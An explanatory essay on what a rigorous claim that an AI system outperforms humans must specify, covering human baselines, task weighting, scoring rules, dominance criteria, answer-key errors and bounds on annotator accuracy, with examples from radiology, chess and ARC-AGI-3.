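# When One Can Rigorously Say That an AI System Outperforms Humans

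## What a claim that AI outperforms humans has to state

A claim that an AI system outperforms humans compares the system's scores on a task with some people's scores on the same task. Researchers make such claims about games, medical diagnosis, programming and much else, and investors, hospitals and lawmakers act on them. If the system does better on every kind of case, the result is clear without any theory. More often it does better than people on some kinds of case and worse on others, and then whether it outperforms them depends on which people and cases the claimant means and how the claimant adds up the wins and losses. Economists have developed several exact methods for adding these up, mostly to compare risky investments, and the methods apply to test scores with little change.

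A claim that AI outperforms humans at chess doesn't need to specify which humans or which measure, because the best programs beat both the average club player and the world champion, whether judged by their mean result or by their result against their toughest human opponent. TechSpot reports that the chess program Stockfish plays at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. On the Elo scale, a gap of 800 means that the stronger side is expected to score about 99 of every 100 points. The exact gap is uncertain because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, but handicap games also suggest that programs are stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records that Leela, another program, beat an international master after starting the game a knight down.

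In radiology, whether an AI system outperforms humans can depend on which radiologists it is compared with. RADAR is a model for abdominal CT scans that Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several hospitals published in *Science* in September 2026. Its developers had the model and 26 radiologists judge the scans of 300 patients. The model's average performance beat 23 of the 26, and three senior radiologists did slightly better, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). Since the group had 11 senior and 15 junior members, RADAR beat every junior and eight of the seniors. It was therefore better than the typical radiologist in the group but worse than the best. The developers' abstract for *RADAR* uses the verb "match".

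General-purpose chatbots show the same split. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult diagnostic cases. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, radiologists in training 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model. This result supports the claim that the model outperforms radiologists in training but refutes the claim that it outperforms radiologists.

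### The parts of a complete claim

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. These choices can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are already artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against five families of definitions, using the same evidence about the systems each time. The claim passed under the family based only on task performance, failed under three others, and could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI had replaced labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another reader might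 change a verdict or two.

A complete claim based on comparing scores has six parts: the system and its setup, the human reference, the task, the conditions and their weights, the score, and the resources each side may use.

A claim has to state the model's version, instructions, tools and number of attempts as well as its name, because they all affect the score. The first RadLE test ran five models in their reasoning modes through the ordinary web interfaces, to copy the way people use them, and its results hold for that set-up. An AI working with a doctor is a different system from the AI alone. When the 26 radiologists had RADAR's help, their sensitivity (the share of real disease they found) rose by about 10%. This is good evidence about doctors working with RADAR, but it does not measure how well RADAR does alone.

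The human reference is the person or group the AI is compared with. The human baseline is the set of measured scores from study participants who represent that reference. The references in current use differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the level of the median human and artificial superintelligence above what large, well-coordinated groups of experts can achieve. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) calls an AI "supercompetent" when it is more competent than every individual human in every productive domain.

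Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, formally describes a task as a set of instances, such as mazes of different sizes and layouts, together with a distribution that fixes how often each instance comes up. The distribution can follow natural frequency, or evaluators can favour the instances that matter most. Here, a condition is a group of instances or circumstances in which someone measures performance separately, such as a patient group, a type of task or a time budget. Its weight is how much it counts towards the overall score. Suppose an AI gets 90% of routine scans right and 50% of rare ones, while doctors get 80% and 70%. The doctors lead by 75% to 70% if both kinds count equally, but the AI leads by 86% to 79% if nine in ten scans are routine.

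Real patient groups differ in this way. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes an international test of an AI system that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. At a setting chosen to keep false alarms low, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did in one screening cohort, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In a second screening cohort, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found about as many significant cancers as radiologists did. The first cohort had 1,108 patients and the second 390, so pooling the patients would give the first about three quarters of the weight without anyone having chosen that weighting.

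The first cohort also shows why a claim has to state the score. Finding more cancers is better and doing more needless biopsies is worse, so there is no single score for comparison until someone decides how many needless biopsies are acceptable for each additional cancer found. Burden's framework allows for this by letting a system's response to an instance be a list of numbers, such as one for performance and one for safety.

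Even when each side gets a single number, the result can depend on the scoring rule. RadLE 2.0, the successor to the 2025 test, gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, for the same answers, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists. Newer models have come out since and may have closed the gap in points.

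Resources are the part that claimants most easily forget: time, money, tools and information. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a formal test for superintelligence, requires that the AI and groups of human experts work under identical constraints, including caps on cost. For each family of tasks it then computes a standardized margin,

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

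where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the mean quality of the AI's and the experts' work, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in a family when $m$ reaches a chosen value such as 2. This is admirably explicit, though $m$ measures how sure one can be of a lead more than how big the lead is. With a mean lead of one point and a standard deviation of ten, $m$ is 1 on a hundred tasks and 2 on four hundred.

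Constraints can be identical for both sides and still differ from normal working conditions. In the RADAR test both sides judged CT images, while a doctor at work usually also has the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results, so the test was fair but narrower than the job. In chess, too, the claim that AI outperforms humans assumes that both sides start with equal material. When Leela gave up two knights in Jerusalem, it won one game, drew three and lost one against opponents who were mostly not masters. A computer crash caused one of the draws.

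*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about an agent for an online strategy game, states most parts of its claim. The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and 69.6% of those against humans rated 100 and above. In every band of opponent ratings, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was above 50%. The paper defines "superhuman" by four results: first place in every official weekly standing, first place under every recomputed rating, a rating interval wholly above the rest of the field, and a significant lead over each of the two strongest humans. A reader who thinks "superhuman" should mean never losing can see that the agent falls short of that standard, since it loses more than one game in six.

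### Scores and how they vary

Suppose five readers take a test and score 50, 60, 60, 80 and 100, for a mean of 70. Five scores of 70 would have the same mean, so the mean alone doesn't show how spread out the scores are. The score distribution does, because it records how often each score occurs, which here is twice for 60 and once for each of the others.

A cumulative distribution function, usually written $F$, gives the same information in a form that is easier to compare. For each score $x$, $F(x)$ is the share of results at or below $x$. In the example, $F(60)$ is 3/5 and $F(80)$ is 4/5. When two groups take the same test, the group with the lower curve is doing better, because a smaller share of its results are at or below each score. Quantiles go in the other direction, from a share to a score. The 80% quantile is the lowest score $x$ for which $F(x)$ is at least 0.8. In the example,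 the 80% quantile is 80 and the 50% quantile, or median, is 60.

A claim that compares distributions also has to state what each distribution is across, which published comparisons often leave out. Suppose ten radiologists each read the same 100 scans, and an AI reads every scan five times. The radiologists' ten total scores form a distribution across people, and the AI's five totals form a distribution across runs. The shares of correct readings for each scan form a distribution across items, and the averages within each patient group form a distribution across conditions.

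The spread of scores across people and the spread across items can look completely different for the same data. Suppose ten radiologists read the same 100 scans, and all get the same 80 right and miss the same 20. There is no spread across people, since everyone scores 80%. The spread across scans is as wide as an average of 80% allows, with 80 scans scoring 100% and 20 scoring 0%. Now suppose an AI misses 20 scans in each of five runs, but a different 20 each time, so that it misses every scan exactly once. It scores 80% on every run, like the doctors, but also 80% on every scan. The difference matters in practice because a majority vote over the AI's five runs would get all 100 scans right, while a majority vote of the ten doctors would still miss 20.

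Burden's notation helps distinguish variation across runs from variation across instances. The response $R(\pi,\mu)$ of a system $\pi$ to an instance $\mu$ may vary from run to run, and the performance $\psi(\pi,\mu)$ is its expected value. Taking the expected value averages out the variation across runs but keeps the variation across instances. If each instance has weight $p(\mu)$, the overall mean is $\sum_\mu p(\mu)\,\psi(\pi,\mu)$, which averages out the variation across instances too.

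The other concept needed is the partial order, a ranking that may leave two things unranked. Suppose one student beats another if she does at least as well in both arithmetic and reading, and better in one of them. A student with 85 in each subject beats a student with 80 in arithmetic and 60 in reading. But a student with 80 in arithmetic and 60 in reading is incomparable to one with 60 in arithmetic and 80 in reading, because each does better in one subject. This is different from being equal, since the two would still be incomparable if the second student's arithmetic score rose to 65. Ranking by the mean leaves no pair unranked, because any two numbers can be put in order.

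### Four criteria and one set of scores

The following scores are invented. Four AI systems and a human reference take the same test under four equally weighted conditions, such as four patient groups or four kinds of programming problem. Each entry is an average over so many people or runs that chance variation can be ignored, so the table shows only the distribution across conditions.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Mean |
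|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| System W | 20 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 75 |
| System X | 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 73.75 |
| System Y | 95 | 45 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| System Z | 45 | 62 | 72 | 91 | 67.5 |

One might say that a system in this table outperforms humans under any of four criteria. The average criterion requires that its weighted mean score be higher than theirs. Second-order stochastic dominance requires that everyone who wants higher scores and dislikes variation in them would prefer the system's results. First-order stochastic dominance requires that the system be at least as likely as humans to reach each score level, and more likely for at least one level. Condition-by-condition dominance requires that it be at least as good as humans in every condition and better in at least one.

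The mean is by far the most familiar of these, but AI researchers have also used the dominance criteria. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) applied the first- and second-order versions to GPT-4o and human participants on two tests of emotion recognition.

When all conditions have equal weight, each criterion implies the next, but not the reverse. Condition-by-condition dominance implies first-order dominance, because a system that is not behind in any condition has at least as many conditions at or above any given score. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because a first-order dominant system is at least as good by the standards of anyone who wants higher scores, including those who also dislike variation. Second-order dominance implies a mean at least as high. The same holds for unequal weights, provided that every weight is positive and the same weights apply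 to the AI and the humans.

At the bottom of the chain, second-order dominance guarantees a mean that is "at least as high", but not necessarily higher. Scores of 60 and 60 dominate scores of 40 and 80 in the second-order sense, since the means are equal and the first pair does not vary. The average criterion requires a higher mean, so under it the two pairs tie. The chain also gives a quick check, because a system whose mean is below the human mean cannot meet any of the three dominance criteria under those weights.

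## Choosing the humans, the test set-up and the answer key

All four criteria take the human scores in the invented table (40, 60, 70 and 90) as given. In a real study, an evaluator produces the scores by picking the people, deciding how long they get and what they may use, and marking both the humans and the AI against an answer key that other people usually wrote. Any of these choices can turn an AI's lead into a deficit before anyone compares means or distributions.

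### Average person, average expert, best human

Claims about general ability, such as the claim that a system is AGI, usually compare the system with the average person, but they still need to specify the population being averaged. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that many useful abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. This sample is sensible for a claim about office work, but it excludes a large share of the world's adults, so a system that scores just below the sample's average could still outperform the average human.

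For skilled work, the average person is too easy to beat. An AI that reads scans better than the average adult may still be worse than any radiologist. Beating the average expert is a much more useful result. If the test resembles the job, it means that replacing a randomly chosen practitioner with the AI would raise the average quality of the work. Some experts may still be better than the AI. Three senior radiologists, for example, outscored RADAR.

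A claim that AI exceeds human ability requires a comparison with the best human. Chess has a world champion who plays in public, but few professions have an equivalent. Studies therefore use the best participant, and how good that person is depends on how many took part. The best of $n$ people drawn at random from a profession is, on average, better than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of its members. That is 91% for ten people and 96% for 26, the number of radiologists in the RADAR test. If an AI only just beat the best of 26, about one radiologist in 27 would probably still be better than the AI.

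Some "human" scores were not achieved by any one person. Suppose ten testers try the same 100 problems, each solves 60, and every problem is solved by at least one of them. It is true that humans can solve 100% of the problems, but that is the score of a hypothetical team that always knows which member is right. An AI that solves 90 would score below "humans" but far above every individual tester.

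### When the human side is a team

Real teams can also do things that none of their members can. *Organizing Intelligence* shows this with a small invented economy. Coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. The competence of a firm is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$,

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar y_1 + 1/\bar y_2},$$

which stays low if either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of $2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8$, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of both has average skills of 5 and 5, and a competence of 5.

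Suppose an AI has a skill of 3 in both coding and writing. On a test of people working alone, it beats every coder and every writer by 3 to 1.8, so it also beats their average. But it loses to the balanced firm by 5 to 3, and even to a firm of eight coders and one writer, which scores 3.06.

An evaluator could have predicted this from the individual scores. People in this example average 5 in coding and 5 in writing, well above the AI's 3 in each. The AI leads only when the evaluator calculates one overall score per person and then averages those scores. Averaging each skill separately gives a better idea of what people could do together.

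The paper calls the set of average skill profiles that a group can reach by mixing its members the group's capability envelope. If each agent $i$ in a group $A$ has a profile $y^i$, the envelope is the convex hull of the profiles,

$$\mathcal{E}(A) = \operatorname{conv}\{y^i : i \in A\}.$$

If we plot each person as a point and stretch a rubber band around all the points, the envelope is everything on or inside the band. For the coders and writers, it is the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9), with (5, 5) at the midpoint. All copies of one AI model have the same skills and sit at the same point, so the envelope of a million copies is still that point.

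Each profile also includes a coordination skill, which governs how output per worker changes as a firm grows. The formula for output per worker in a firm of $m$ workers includes the factor $(1+m)^{\bar y_* - 1}$, where $\bar y_*$ is the firm's average coordination. When $\bar y_*$ is below 1, friction between workers eventually outweighs the gains from dividing the work, and a firm of coders and writers, whose coordination is 0.75, does best with six people. If it is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. The economy also has coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 in both coding and writing but a coordination of 0.97. Any test of individuals would rank them last, yet adding one to a balanced firm of six raises its output from about 83 to 91.

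The paper uses these quantities to separate four regimes of AI:

| Regime | Coding and writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Competence at least that of the average person working alone, but not above the best human in every skill | At least the human average, but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every human in both skills | At most 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human in every skill | Above 1 |
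| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human in both skills | Above 1 and above every human |

The choice between comparing an AI with individuals and comparing it with teams matters most for minimal AGI, which can beat the average person and still lose to a firm. A team's average level in a skill can't exceed its best member's, so no mixture of people can match a supercompetent AI's competence, although a human firm that coordinates better could in principle still produce more.

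These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of real firms. If anything, they understate human firms' skills. The model averages coding skill over all of a firm's workers, as if the writers did half of the coding. A real firm would give the coding to the coders and the writing to the writers, and would score closer to 9 on both skills. There is also some measured evidence that pooling matters. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, crowds of people beat crowds of GPT-4o answers at recognizing emotions.

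Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to comparing AI alone with humans alone. They want evaluators to measure how much better a person does with the AI, since that is how people will use many systems. They also cite evidence that the most accurate standalone model can make a human–AI team less useful, because its users find it harder to predict. Their comparison is the right one for a doctor deciding whether to use an AI. It can't replace the solo comparison where the AI will work alone, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car needs standalone testing.

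### The people who actually take the test

The people who take a test are often those who were easy to recruit. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed published human baselines. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026), the review's findings included small or convenience samples, test sets that differed between people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

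Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 reports that introduce benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 give no human score, and about 28 more give a score without the number of participants. Only one report states a time limit for the participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. The original studies may have been done carefully, but readers can't tell, so they don't know what level of human performance a model has exceeded.

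*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would fix most of this with little effort. Developers who follow it report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative. These details don't make a sample representative, but readers can use them to judge which claim the sample can support.

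Romero and colleagues go further and try to correct for the sample. They start with test items for which the share of people who answered correctly is known, mostly from school assessments and reasoning tests. A language model rates how much each item demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. A language model also receives the item, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and estimates the share $p^W$ of the whole world's population who would get the item right. The item's difficulty is then

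$$L = -\log_B p^W.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, an item that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and an item that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. An AI's level on such a scale shows where it ranks among all humans, regardless of who took the original test.

The method depends on the language model's estimates, which can't be checked directly because nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues checked a smaller step instead. They gave the models results for one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them predict the full sample's results. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the best model's predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, a more varied international school assessment, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups'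 unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full sample's, so the models' adjustment seems to have made the ranking of TIMSS items worse.

The scales also need work. The best-fitting base was about 32 for the volume of material an item involves but about 1 for comprehension, which means that items rated higher for comprehension were no harder for people. The approach is promising for homogeneous tests, but a claim that an AI is "above 99% of humanity" would currently depend on a language model's guess about most of humanity.

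### Set-up and time

Even with fixed people and fixed questions, the way people take the test can determine whether they outperform an AI system. Kang and colleagues showed 960 images with questions to 153 participants in four ways. The image stayed up for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant wanted, and the question came before or after it. On two-option questions, people who saw the image briefly and the question afterwards got 66.9% right, while people who knew the question first and took their time got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models given the same items, 13 beat the people who saw the image briefly, and six beat the people who had time.

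For most claims, the second comparison is fairer, because models normally get the question and the image together. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, along with the same items, answer options and scoring for both sides. They don't treat the resulting human score as the limit of human ability. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but their participants reached only 60.6% even with unlimited time. The two studies used different item sets and answer formats, so the gap is approximate. Much of it is probably because the participants saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. A model that reads the full-resolution image may beat them only because it has more visual detail.

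The AI's set-up matters just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that its scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the scoring compares the number of actions that the AI and humans need. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, gives the exact formula. The score for a completed level is

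$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the AI's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the humans gets 25% for the level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The first level of a game has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. The game score is the weighted average, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

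The baseline $h$ is the upper median of the action counts of first-time players who completed the level. It excludes players who failed the level, so it represents the typical successful player, who is probably better than the typical player.

A score of 100% also doesn't require the AI to match the humans on every level. Suppose a game has three levels and $h$ is 20 on each. An AI takes 40 actions on the first level and 18 on each of the others. Its level scores are 0.25, 1.15 and 1.15, with the last two capped. The weighted average is $(0.25 + 2.30 + 3.45)/6 = 1$, so the AI gets 100% for the game even though it took twice as many actions as the humans on the first level.

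In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 under different set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% score without mentioning the adapter.

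Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The standard set-up is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. For a comparison with humans, the adapted result seems to be better evidence, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier and the adapter gives the model a similar ability. A claim based on that result should include the adapter as part of the system and specify that the comparison was based on the number of actions. The formula doesn't count thinking time or money, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median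 tested human on 96% of levels.

When time does count, the amount allowed can decide who wins. *RE-Bench*, published in 2024 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The claim "AI outperforms experts at machine-learning research" was therefore true of these agents and experts at two hours but not at eight. The agents are now two years old, so the results can't show who leads at any of these time budgets today. A claim about such work has to state the time budget, and preferably give results at several.

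### Answer keys that people wrote

In chess and ARC-AGI-3, the rules determine how well a player did. Many other tests score each answer against a label that people chose, often by majority vote, so a model loses points for a correct answer when the label is wrong.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scans and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that reads every scan correctly scores 95%. A doctor who makes the same 50 mistakes as the key, plus 20 others, scores 98%. The doctor's true accuracy is 93%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. This can happen even without carelessness, if the doctor learned the same rules of thumb as the people who wrote the key.

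The answer keys of some well-known benchmarks don't match what most people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people a sample of items from nine benchmarks about social situations, morality, humor and similar matters. On average, their answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its key marks "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated the remark's supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

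Questions like these may have no correct answer for the key to record. Ying and colleagues argue that a test of human-like judgment should record the distribution of people's answers and compare the model with that distribution. This would measure how closely a model resembles people, but not whether it outperforms them. It's hard to see what outperforming people would mean on a question where their opinion is the standard.

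Researchers could at least report how much their annotators agree, but many don't. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language-technology papers in which people judged long texts. Only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported any measure of agreement.

### Bounding the true accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows how to use agreement between annotators to compare a model with people when nobody knows the true answers. It proves an upper bound on the annotators' average true accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

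The upper bound rests on the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Write $a_i$ for the unknown true accuracy of annotator $i$. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators' successes are positively correlated, meaning that annotator $i$ is at least as likely to be right when annotator $j$ is right as in general. Then both are right with probability at least $a_i a_j$, and they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs of the $K$ annotators, including each annotator paired with himself or herself, and taking the square root gives

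$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i \;\le\; U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives. The assumption is plausible, because some items are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. If annotators share mistakes, they agree more often and the bound goes up, which makes it harder to certify a model. Shared mistakes therefore can't produce a false certificate through this bound.

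Annotators always agree with themselves, so the self-pairs inflate $U$ when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a version without them. If two different annotators agree on 81% of items on average, this version puts the annotators' average accuracy at no more than 90%. This bound is tighter, but it isn't guaranteed to hold when annotators differ in skill. For example, if three annotators have accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60%, succeed independently and never make the same mistake, their average accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives an upper bound of 79.4%. Even an error this small could matter when a result is close.

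For the lower bound, let $\ell_M$ be the model's label, $\ell_G$ the key's label and $\ell_\star$ the true one. Xu and colleagues assume that on the items where the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. It follows that

$$P(\ell_M = \ell_G) \le P(\ell_M = \ell_\star),$$

so the model's ordinary score against the key is no higher than its true accuracy. The reason is simple. The model's score consists of the items where model and key are both right, plus those where they make the same mistake. Its true accuracy consists of the items where both are right, plus those where only the model is right. By the assumption, the last group is at least as large as the group of shared mistakes.

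An appendix to the paper shows how large the effect can be. On questions with two possible answers, one labeler is right 70% of the time. A second is right 80% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, or $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 74\%$ overall. If the first labeler's answers served as the key, the second would score only $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 68\%$.

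Xu and colleagues applied the bounds to two older language benchmarks. SST-2 has 1,821 test items with three annotators each, and the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. SNLI has 10,000 items with five annotators each, and the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for the average annotator, with self-pairs | 96.0% | 90.4% |
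| Upper bound, without self-pairs | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Lower bound for the best model listed | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

Both models exceed even the looser upper bound. On SST-5, a version of the sentiment test with five possible answers, the best model's lower bound was 59.1% and the upper bound for people was at least 66.0%, so the method could not certify that the model outperforms people. The model could still be better or worse than people, because the bounds overlap.

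The SNLI figures also suggest that a model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, contrary to a common belief. An upper bound of 87.9% corresponds to pairs of annotators agreeing on about 77% of items, while SemBERT agreed with the combined label on 91.9%.

Because the bounds come from a finite number of items, Xu and colleagues also compute a confidence score,

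$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of items, and $t_u$ and $t_l$ are safety margins that together use up the gap between the bounds. The score is 0.9999 for SemBERT but only 0.62 for StructBERT, mainly because SST-2 has far fewer items. Both scores use the tighter upper bound, and they say how likely the result is if the assumptions hold.

The assumption behind the lower bound is the most worrying. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the doctor broke it by making the same mistakes as the answer key. A model trained on labels from the same kind of annotators could also make those mistakes, and would then score above its true accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on 100 generated images, in which ten annotators had to find the most common color or shape, and the assumptions held. But the models in that test had learned from other generated images,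 so they could not have picked up the annotators' habits. The paper recommends getting true labels for some items wherever possible, which seems essential for a model trained on human labels.

The certificate also compares the model with a weak human reference, a single annotator chosen at random. The majority vote of five annotators may well be more accurate than any one of them, and experts may be better still.

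### When nobody can write the key

For some tasks, even the best experts can't supply true labels for even a few items. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that AI could far surpass people in such areas without anyone noticing. If grandmasters had started grading the moves of chess programs in 1970, their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have become less reliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Chess programs can be ranked without expert grades because they can play each other.

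Medicine has no such tournament. If an AI finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, the finding counts as a false alarm under the answer key. The patient may develop a visible tumor a year later, but someone has to go back and check to learn that the AI was right. Manheim thinks treatment is even harder to judge, because if an AI prescribes a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

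Manheim adds that a test can't show how far ahead an AI is once both sides score close to full marks. The ARC-AGI-3 formula has this problem because it caps the score for each level. An AI that needs 7% fewer actions than the human baseline already reaches the cap, so it gets the same score as one that needs 50% fewer. *VISTA* therefore also reports total actions, which distinguish runs with equal scores.

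A partial answer to Manheim is to check whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, and we can know that before the tournament starts.

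Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game in a position without pawns or castling, yet it shifted Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder that allowed mate. Eight times as much search made the contradictions 3 to 6.6 times rarer but didn't remove them.

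These checks prove that a model makes mistakes, which is useful when people might otherwise trust it blindly, but they can't prove that it outperforms anyone. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all of the chess checks and be useless. A model can also fail the checks and still outperform humans, since Leela gives inconsistent evaluations and still beats masters.

Better evidence for superiority comes from results that can be verified without a better expert. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, even one that no human could have found. For this reason, Manheim expected people to notice superhuman ability in mathematics, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Real-world outcomes can provide this check in other fields, as when a later biopsy shows who was right about a scan.

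But outcomes exist only for decisions that somebody carried out. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect is in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect will commit another crime. Manheim's rejected prescriptions raise the same problem. A randomized trial could show whether the AI prescribes better than doctors, but only if doctors agree to give some patients a treatment they would advise against.

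## Comparing averages

Once an evaluator has scores for both sides, a short formula expresses the average criterion. Let $a_c$ and $h_c$ be the AI's and the humans' mean scores in condition $c$, and let $w_c$ be the weight of that condition, with all the weights adding up to 1. The AI meets the criterion if

$$\sum_c w_c\,(a_c - h_c) > 0.$$

A lead in one condition can therefore make up for a deficit in another, and the weights set the rate of exchange.

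The mean is the right criterion for a lot of ordinary work. Suppose a company wants software to read its invoices and pays a clerk to correct each mistake. Over 10,000 invoices, the number of mistakes is 10,000 times the mean error rate, so a lower mean error rate leads to lower correction costs, whether the mistakes are on printed or handwritten invoices. This assumes that every mistake costs about the same to correct and that the mean weights each kind of invoice by how often the company receives it. If one kind of mistake costs ten times as much, the company can count it ten times and still use the mean. But the mean is the wrong criterion if failure on one kind of case would be unacceptable however well the software did elsewhere, because it lets success on other cases offset that failure.

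All four systems in the invented table pass with equal weights. W leads the humans by 10 points, X by 8.75, Y by 5 and Z by 2.5. W is 20 points behind in condition 1 and ahead by 25, 25 and 10 in the others, an average of 20. If condition 1 makes up a share $w$ of the cases and the other three share the rest equally, W's lead is

$$-20w + 20(1-w) = 20 - 40w.$$

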